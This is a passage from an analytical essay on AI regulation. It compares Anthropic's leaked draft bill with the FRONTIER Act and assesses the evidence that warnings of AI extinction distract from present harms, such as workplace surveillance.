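| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses |
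| Who hires and pays them | The developer, if payment does not depend on the result | The developer hires them; the same payment rule for yearly audits |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden | Not expressly overridden |
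| Changing the standards later | Only Congress | Commerce issues standards and updates them |

The triggers attracted criticism, but both bills follow California law on them. The bills differ more in the causes they list. If a model helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed 200 people, the FRONTIER Act would count that as a catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, would not. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same three causes for the draft. Anthropic's own warnings don't explain why chemical weapons should be exempt.

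### Evaluators

Both bills let AI companies hire their own examiners, so the complaint that labs would pay their own auditors applies to both. The FRONTIER Act's safeguard is to license the examiners. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Anthropic's draft has no such check. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

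Letting a developer choose its evaluator can make a dangerous model much more likely to pass. Suppose five evaluators are available, and each has an 80% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous. If an official assigns one at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, the model passes unless all five would have caught the problem. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the model has a 67% chance of passing. The gap would be narrower in practice, because real evaluators would use similar methods and make similar mistakes.

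The Decoder reported that the framework Anthropic published in June included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. That would have been a better safeguard than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers choose from a restricted list. The Act also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct, so they would have less to fear from writing a careless report.

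### Who can stop a model

The bills differ most over who can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop developing, selling or internally using a model after a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. It could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Courts could intervene before the final order only on constitutional grounds, and could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

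Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence. The model would stay available until Commerce persuaded a federal judge to block it, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

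There is a serious argument for involving a judge early. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in about $178 million a day. A mistaken or spiteful order blocking a model that brought in half of that would cost the company about $4 billion in revenue over 45 days. A judge would also make it harder to repeat what happened in June, when officials may have blocked Anthropic's models for reasons unrelated to safety.

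The public has more at stake, however. The same 45-day order would be worth the lost sales if it lowered the chance of a $500 billion disaster by more than 0.8 percentage points. So the better procedure depends partly on how often officials would be right and how much damage a model could do during the legal dispute. Amodei's September warning about AI agents taking over the internet suggests that the damage could be enormous and fast.

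A court could also step in early without favouring the developer. It could issue a temporary order within hours and hold a full hearing a week later, with instructions to weigh the danger on both sides. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

### State laws and later changes

Both bills would override the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that deal with disclosure, audits and incident reports, but would leave child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law.

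Amodei had said in June that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The draft did not meet that condition, because it left out the framework's protection against lenient evaluators. It would also have replaced state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. Commerce could not have tightened the federal standards without another act of Congress, which Hashim found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief that AI is improving quickly. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully able to improve itself as soon as 2027.

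The FRONTIER Act also makes concessions to industry. It lets Commerce raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers, so officials could change them only to exempt companies. It treats protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves room for optimistic estimates of the benefits. Anthropic's draft is better in a few places, and Hashim credits it with stronger rules on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

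### Anthropic's defence

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the leak caused a backlash and put the company on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints his reply and disputes it point by point.

Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see how Anthropic's framework might look as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He admitted that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that companies can shut down their models. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and he compared the court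 procedure to the one American officials use for urgent workplace dangers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are limited and usually reversible, while losing control of an AI system might not be. He added that under the workplace law, a judge can stop a dangerous practice before the employer is notified. Cimino's example therefore supports a faster procedure than the one critics saw in his company's draft.

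Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both can be right only if the bar is limited to suspensions on safety grounds. The FRONTIER Act words a similar bar this way, making its emergency orders the only means by which a federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

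Amodei gave his own account on December 7, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people should now judge the company by its actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted his team had gone beyond its task by producing what looked like a complete bill, and that the language overriding state laws was too broad. He had not read the text himself. According to 华尔街见闻, he said the text was never a serious attempt to pass a law, and that for a real bill he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

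This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the bill's policies. Amodei may well not have read it, but lobbyists routinely circulate text that chief executives have not read, and legislators can still copy it. His explanation makes a deliberate plan by Amodei less likely, but it is weak evidence of what the company's Washington office wanted, and that office's work would have ended up in the law.

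Amodei also made promises that outsiders can check. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report with a translation of his post, lists measures he said Anthropic would support, including mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and a power to delay or block dangerous models. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. If Anthropic's next draft contains the self-certified evaluators and the one-sided instructions to judges, his critics will have a much stronger case.

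### Promises at the White House

At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers some of the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act, including internal controls and audits. The act would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but a company that breaks the accord risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

The timing of the voluntary promise fits the theory of capture through weak rules better than anything else in the record. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had alarmed the public three weeks earlier, and a voluntary promise is an easy way to calm people who might otherwise demand a law. But Trump had opposed new regulation long before the alarm, so the companies may only have accepted what he offered. The FRONTIER Act had also been in committee for two months by then, which is common for any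 bill.

Voluntary promises can lead to law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models and protect them from theft. Several later published detailed safety policies, and states turned parts of those policies into law. Congress could follow the 2026 accord with legislation or let the accord take its place. The companies could help get legislation passed by supporting a bill that makes their promises legally binding.

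Companies have also used fear of falling behind China to argue for weak rules. In March 2025 OpenAI warned that China was catching up and asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws if the developers cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping its safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it leaves every country in more danger.

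### Campaign money

Companies and investors have spent heavily on political committees, and their donations are better evidence of which laws they want than their speeches are. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes strict state AI laws and favours a single national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees by February 2026.

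That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules. Known funding to oppose strict rules came to $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. These sums predate most of the 2026 campaign, and Public First Action had other donors.

Amodei has described Anthropic's spending as a counterweight to Leading the Future, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). He also wrote in a post that after California passed SB 53, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A company that wanted only weak rules would have no reason to do this, but one hoping to gain from strict rules might. Many readers of the post accused him of that motive, and some said he wanted to crush open-weight competitors.

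### Which companies fit the charge

The industry's record fits capture through weak rules better than capture through strict rules. The best-funded committees oppose strict laws, three of the largest developers fought SB 1047, and the industry's most recent agreement with the White House is voluntary. But the companies that fit this pattern best are not the ones that warn most about catastrophe.

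Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have sought weak rules most consistently, and they did so by dismissing talk of catastrophe. The accusation that companies use such talk to get weak rules therefore does not apply to them.

**OpenAI** comes closest to fitting the accusation. Its leaders have warned that AI could cause human extinction and called for regulation in general, but the company has opposed or tried to soften several specific proposals, in Brussels in 2022, Sacramento in 2024 and Washington in 2025. It usually argued that its systems were safe enough, that another level of government should act, or that China would win the AI race. It did welcome two state disclosure laws, after they had become much milder than California's SB 1047.

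**Google** has acted much like OpenAI, though its public campaign has been quieter. Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and the company opposed SB 1047 and sought exemptions from the European law. There is little evidence on **xAI**, but Musk's support for SB 1047 counts against the charge.

**Anthropic** has worked for stronger laws than its competitors wanted, which cost it money and caused it political trouble. It has also tried to weaken enforcement against itself, modestly in SB 1047 and much more in the leaked draft. If Congress had passed that draft instead of the FRONTIER Act, the public would have lost some protection because of one company's influence, even if the draft was still better than no federal law. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture. No member of Congress introduced the draft, so it remains an attempt at weak capture.

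Some congressional offices asked Anthropic for legislative language, and its warnings probably helped, because the offices would have had less reason to ask a company that called the danger imaginary. A reputation for worrying about AI can therefore give a company a chance to write the first draft of a rule, including the parts about who may inspect the company and who may stop it. Obernolte and Trahan had already produced a stricter text, so legislators who want to regulate AI do not have to start from Anthropic's.

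## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

Even before the extinction statement, critics were calling warnings of AI catastrophe a distraction. On May 15, 2023, two weeks before the statement's release, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by urging readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The day after the release, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the signatories had singled out extinction. It argued that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

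That June, an editorial in Nature made two complaints that scholars on both sides still cite. The first was that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens the arguments for regulating them. The second was that such talk lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other people out.

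In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accused the editors of ignoring a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk near 1 in 100. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, suggests that a technology that might kill eight billion people should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

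His rule is a reason to pay attention to extinction, but we can't learn from it where that attention comes from. Price accepts that limited time and money force people to choose. The charge of distraction is a causal claim, and to test it we need to know how concern about present harms changed when talk of extinction increased.

### The argument in premises

Most people who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms do so in a sentence or two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turned the claim into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk has four effects, which the table lists. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the paper assessed whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it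 would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics and others are prominent too | Probably not; executives were already powerful | It could |
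| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Little evidence | Little evidence | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one problem does not always reduce attention to another. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, people worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudiced text from training data, while people worried about losing control of AI may consider this a waste of effort. Overall, they find the argument "largely unsupported".

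One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training more powerful models. Some of their conclusions also rest on weak evidence. As evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, they cite Google's chief executive calling biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and OpenAI allegedly using contracts to stop employees from reporting safety problems to regulators. But one such statement is little evidence of what a company usually discusses, and a company could silence its employees about today's problems while its executives talked freely about distant ones.

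Their evidence about politicians is better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. However, three states have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, so legislators now spend time on it.

The reconstruction also includes more than the critics need to prove. They would still have an argument if they showed only one of the four effects. For example, if talk of extinction led politicians to neglect present harms, it would be a distraction even if it had no effect on investment.

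### What talk of extinction could divert

Talk of extinction could divert public concern, press coverage, research money or lawmakers' time, and evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. People can worry about two things at once, so concern has no obvious limit. The other three are finite, at least in the short run, but talk of extinction may displace subjects unrelated to AI rather than coverage, funding or debate about AI's present harms.

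Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 hearings a year, four of them on AI, all about present harms. After a prominent warning, it holds six on AI, two of them about catastrophe. The share of AI hearings about present harms falls to two-thirds, but their number stays at four because the two extra hearings replaced ones on other subjects. If the committee had kept to four AI hearings and given two to catastrophe, present harms would have lost half their time. Only the second case is distraction, so critics need to show that attention to present harms fell or would otherwise have grown faster, not just that its share of the AI debate shrank.

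The charge can also mean either that someone raises the alarm to draw attention away from something else, or that the alarm does so whatever the speaker intended. Dario Amodei's long record of worry about AI makes it less likely that he is diverting attention deliberately, but no less likely that his warnings do so by accident.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey service, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans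 and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

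Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and benefits. They were asked about three things:

- **Capability:** how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question combined likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2, and about all three in Study 3. The table shows how ratings changed after people read the existential headlines.

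| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
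| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests would produce three or four p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

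The headlines clearly made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased belief that AI could cause such harms. In Study 3, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious when compared with the end of humanity. After adjustment, the fall only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, meant partly to check such results, found a small change in the opposite direction. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among Americans like those in the sample. But Study 3 included no Britons, who made up half of Study 2's sample. Its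 participants also rated every statement in each category, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. Either change, or chance, might explain the different results. The claim in the article's title that the narratives "do not distract" is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

The design also leaves some kinds of distraction untested. Participants read five headlines and answered questions in a single survey, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do, or whether any effect lasts. Participants also read about extinction in addition to whatever else they had read that week, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. The participants were members of the public, and officials and editors may react differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research,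 similarly finds that the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Press coverage and online searches

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found that extinction took up little of the news coverage of AI risks, which suggests that it had not crowded out present harms. They collected English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects that each article described. About 7% of the articles mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned risks to society, and a third mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights.

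The period covers the extinction statement and the months of alarm around it, but the figures combine almost three years, so they cannot show, for example, whether articles about bias became rarer in June 2023. The researchers also could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. The data end long before the alarms of 2026, so existential risk may have a larger share of the news now.

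In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compared Google searches from before, during and after that spring's alarm about extinction. Searches for "AI ethics" and for copyright in connection with AI were higher afterwards, as were searches for several organisations that work on present harms. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on these results.

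Interest in AI generally was growing that year, so these increases could have occurred even if talk of extinction drew some attention away from present harms. Grunewald therefore used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and searches for Bender rose by 0.4. For the other ten topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

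These results suggest that talk of extinction drew a little attention away from two topics and increased attention to two others. The model works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, which Grunewald admits is unlikely. A news story about a lawsuit, for instance, could have sent people to search for copyright in a week when nobody was discussing extinction. He also says he is closer to people who worry about catastrophe than to those who study present harms. His work is useful mainly because he looked for evidence while most people on both sides simply asserted that they were right.

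### Research money

Grunewald also checked grants from the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, two large American donors in this field, to see whether organisations that work on present harms had lost funding. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, but set no timetable.

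These sums make a collapse in funding very unlikely, but they come from an early check. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have settled the August grants before the extinction statement came out. Grunewald's figures also cover few recipients and no government research budgets. They cannot show whether the same groups would have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. The groups might also have received less, since the alarm may have persuaded foundations that AI in general deserved more of their money.

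### Lawmakers' time

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried in November 2023 that speculation about the future would crowd out more immediate challenges. He was commenting on the occasion of the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, which is a fairly good example for critics who share his worry. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. But the summit might never have taken place without the alarm about extinction. If so, the fourth roundtable gave present harms time they would not otherwise have had.

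President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risk. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued earlier that month that talk of existential harm "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. The bills are weaker evidence of attention to present harms, because introducing one takes a legislator very little effort.

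*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. These committees study AI and advise legislators or governors on policy. None of the reports discussed the danger that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, while 44% discussed misinformation. If talk of AI escaping human control had come to dominate lawmakers' thinking, at least some of these reports should have mentioned that danger.

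The reports did not cover present harms well either. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees emphasised benefits over risks and often discussed risks briefly and vaguely. Optimism about AI may therefore have drawn more attention away from present harms than fear of it did.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the United States Senate. It examines the 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, which began with Sam Altman's testimony about licensing. Ten of the 16 participants came from industry, and senators largely accepted their broad claims about what AI would one day achieve. The study concludes that this talk of benefits sidelined harms such as automated scams against older people. Because it identifies common themes in the testimony, it cannot show what senators would otherwise have discussed. But it offers a plausible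 rival explanation for the neglect of present harms that does not depend on talk of extinction.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against the industry

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) presents the most forceful recent version of the distraction argument, with a focus on Europe. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, argues that AI companies drew attention to future dangers to protect themselves from rules on present ones. He thinks executives may have plotted this in a secret meeting, but that they more likely saw how powerful the idea of existential risk was and used it.

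Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. A few years ago, he writes, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven harms, and official documents such as those of the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never listed the collapse of society among them. In the spring of 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which the companies regarded as a threat to their profits. Open letters about catastrophe followed. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had adopted the letters' language and was praising voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. "A few months later", he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

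He is broadly right about the change in language, although officials had heard of the danger before 2023 and taken it less seriously. An Obama administration report from October 2016, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), describes a scenario in which machines far more intelligent than people leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But the report concluded that such long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy", a line highlighted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). The US Chamber of Commerce was also unworried, and told the White House that fears of rogue AI came from a misunderstanding of the technology.

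The speech itself supports him less. Von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023, but soon afterwards she called the AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world" and asked the Parliament to adopt it "as soon as possible". She mentioned the American companies' voluntary promises as an example of dialogue with industry. She said that companies in Europe would commit themselves to the AI Act's principles before it came into force, so the voluntary action she was asking for would precede the law rather than replace it.

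The timing is an even bigger problem for the argument. After the speech, the European Union finished negotiating the AI Act and adopted it. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission (2025) proposed to loosen it on November 19, 2025, which was 26 months after the speech rather than a few months. The long delay does not rule out a connection, but it left more time for other causes, and there were several.

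The Commission said it wanted to make the economy more competitive and cut businesses' administrative burdens by at least a quarter. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission also hoped to head off criticism from large technology companies. It had already weakened some environmental laws after complaints from business and the American government. Pressure from business and Washington could explain both retreats, whereas fear of AI cannot explain the environmental one. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a practical reason for the delay as well, explaining that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed to comply.

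The amended law, which took effect on July 27, 2026, does give Kayser-Bril some support, because it postponed rules on present harms. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay covers high-risk systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Their developers and users now have until December 2027 to comply. Officials who had come to think of AI mainly as a future danger might have found these rules easier to put off. However, the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the same amendments banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, and officials who had lost interest in present harms would have been unlikely to add such bans.

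Kayser-Bril could strengthen his case with evidence from inside the Commission, such as a memo that cited existential risk as a reason to delay the rules on hiring software. Without such evidence, ordinary lobbying over costs better explains the delay. The companies did lobby to soften the AI Act, but in the 2022 example, OpenAI did so by stressing how safe its systems were.

### Whether the worries reinforce each other

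People who reject the distraction argument often also claim that worry about one kind of AI harm increases worry about others. The rise in belief in immediate harms in Study 1 is some evidence for this, although the effect was weaker in Study 3 and was not significant after adjustment there. After the experiments came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, publicly admitted that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed to Biden's executive order as a case in which campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk had unintentionally helped each other.

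The two sets of campaigners may also want some of the same policies. The 2016 White House report argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, as practice for worse ones. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in August 2023, similarly argued that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction. For example, a law giving outside researchers access to AI models would help those testing for racial bias and those testing whether a model gives advice on biological weapons.

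Whether the policies overlap depends on how legislators write them. Even if the public worries about both catastrophic risk and present harms, a law may deal with only one. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed are mainly about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with the Illinois law would have no reason to examine software that unfairly rejects older job applicants.

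Campaigners have started to test which worries move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they can rate everything as important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last.

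Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These results suggest that talk of extinction is unlikely to distract people from concerns about their jobs, which they find more compelling.

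However, the ranking is relative, so a message can come last out of six and still affect people. The survey did not test whether hearing about extinction made anyone less concerned about work. It also predates the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the public may now find warnings of extinction more compelling than it did in 2025.

Trippenbach, who works for the Seismic Foundation, and his colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it. They conclude that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead, to create political demand for rules on AI, including rules against the most severe risks. This reverses the strategy that critics suspect, because it would use present harms to build support for action on catastrophe. Critics could then complain that a warehouse worker who signs a petition because she fears for her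 job might help pass a law that applies only to disasters.

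## How employers monitor workers, and what harm it does

Critics who call the extinction warnings a distraction often cite workplace surveillance as an overlooked harm. It is easier to study than most harms from AI, because employers have used electronic monitoring for decades and researchers have debated its effects since the 1980s. Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, list grocery stores, hospitals, call centres, trucking, fast food, hotels and warehouses among the places where researchers and workers have documented surveillance.

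### From a record to a reprimand

Monitoring begins when a device records something a worker does. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sorted monitoring tools by type of job in *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). The table gives examples of these tools and of measures that software could calculate from their data.

| Job | What employers may record | What software could calculate |
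|---|---|---|
| Office or call-centre worker | Keystrokes, mouse movements, screenshots, webcam images, calls | Active minutes per hour, average call length |
| Driver | Location, speed, braking, eye movements | Late deliveries, moments of distraction |
| Warehouse worker | Scans, location, body movements | Items per hour, idle minutes |
| Healthcare worker | Location, visit logs, sound and video | Visits per day, minutes per patient |

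Software then compares the worker's figure with a benchmark, usually based on the speed of a sample of other workers. Suppose a warehouse expects 120 items an hour. A worker who scans 900 items in seven and a half hours meets the target exactly. If a conveyor belt jams for 45 minutes and she works at the same pace the rest of the time, she scans 810 items and her rate falls to 108, or 10% below the target. Unlike a supervisor who saw the belt stop, a manager who sees only the score would not know why she missed the target.

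In many workplaces, a manager uses the score to decide whom to coach, promote or warn. In others, software does part of the manager's job, such as assigning shifts or sending warnings. Khan and Bernhardt write that workers at Amazon and Uber have long documented "robo-firing", or dismissal by software.

Surveillance and algorithmic management often go together, but an employer can use either without the other. A shop can keep camera footage of its staff in case of theft without using software to manage them, and an employer can use a program to assign shifts by seniority without monitoring anyone.

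Algorithmic management can remove the person a worker would have explained a problem to. A researcher told GAO that hotel housekeepers may be unable to finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor in the building could hear the reason and find some, but if software manages the housekeeper from a distance, she may just get a reprimand.

### What newer AI adds

Older tools mostly count and time what workers do, while newer ones also interpret it. Call-centre software rates how cheerful or sympathetic a worker sounds, and other systems estimate emotions from a face or voice. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025, describes errors these tools can make. A tone detector may mark down a worker for not sounding cheerful on a call where cheerfulness would be offensive, and it may misjudge people with accents. Emotion software may wrongly read anger or unhappiness more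 often in workers of some races. At the end of September 2026, California banned employers from using AI to predict workers' emotional states, as Merchant reported in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026).

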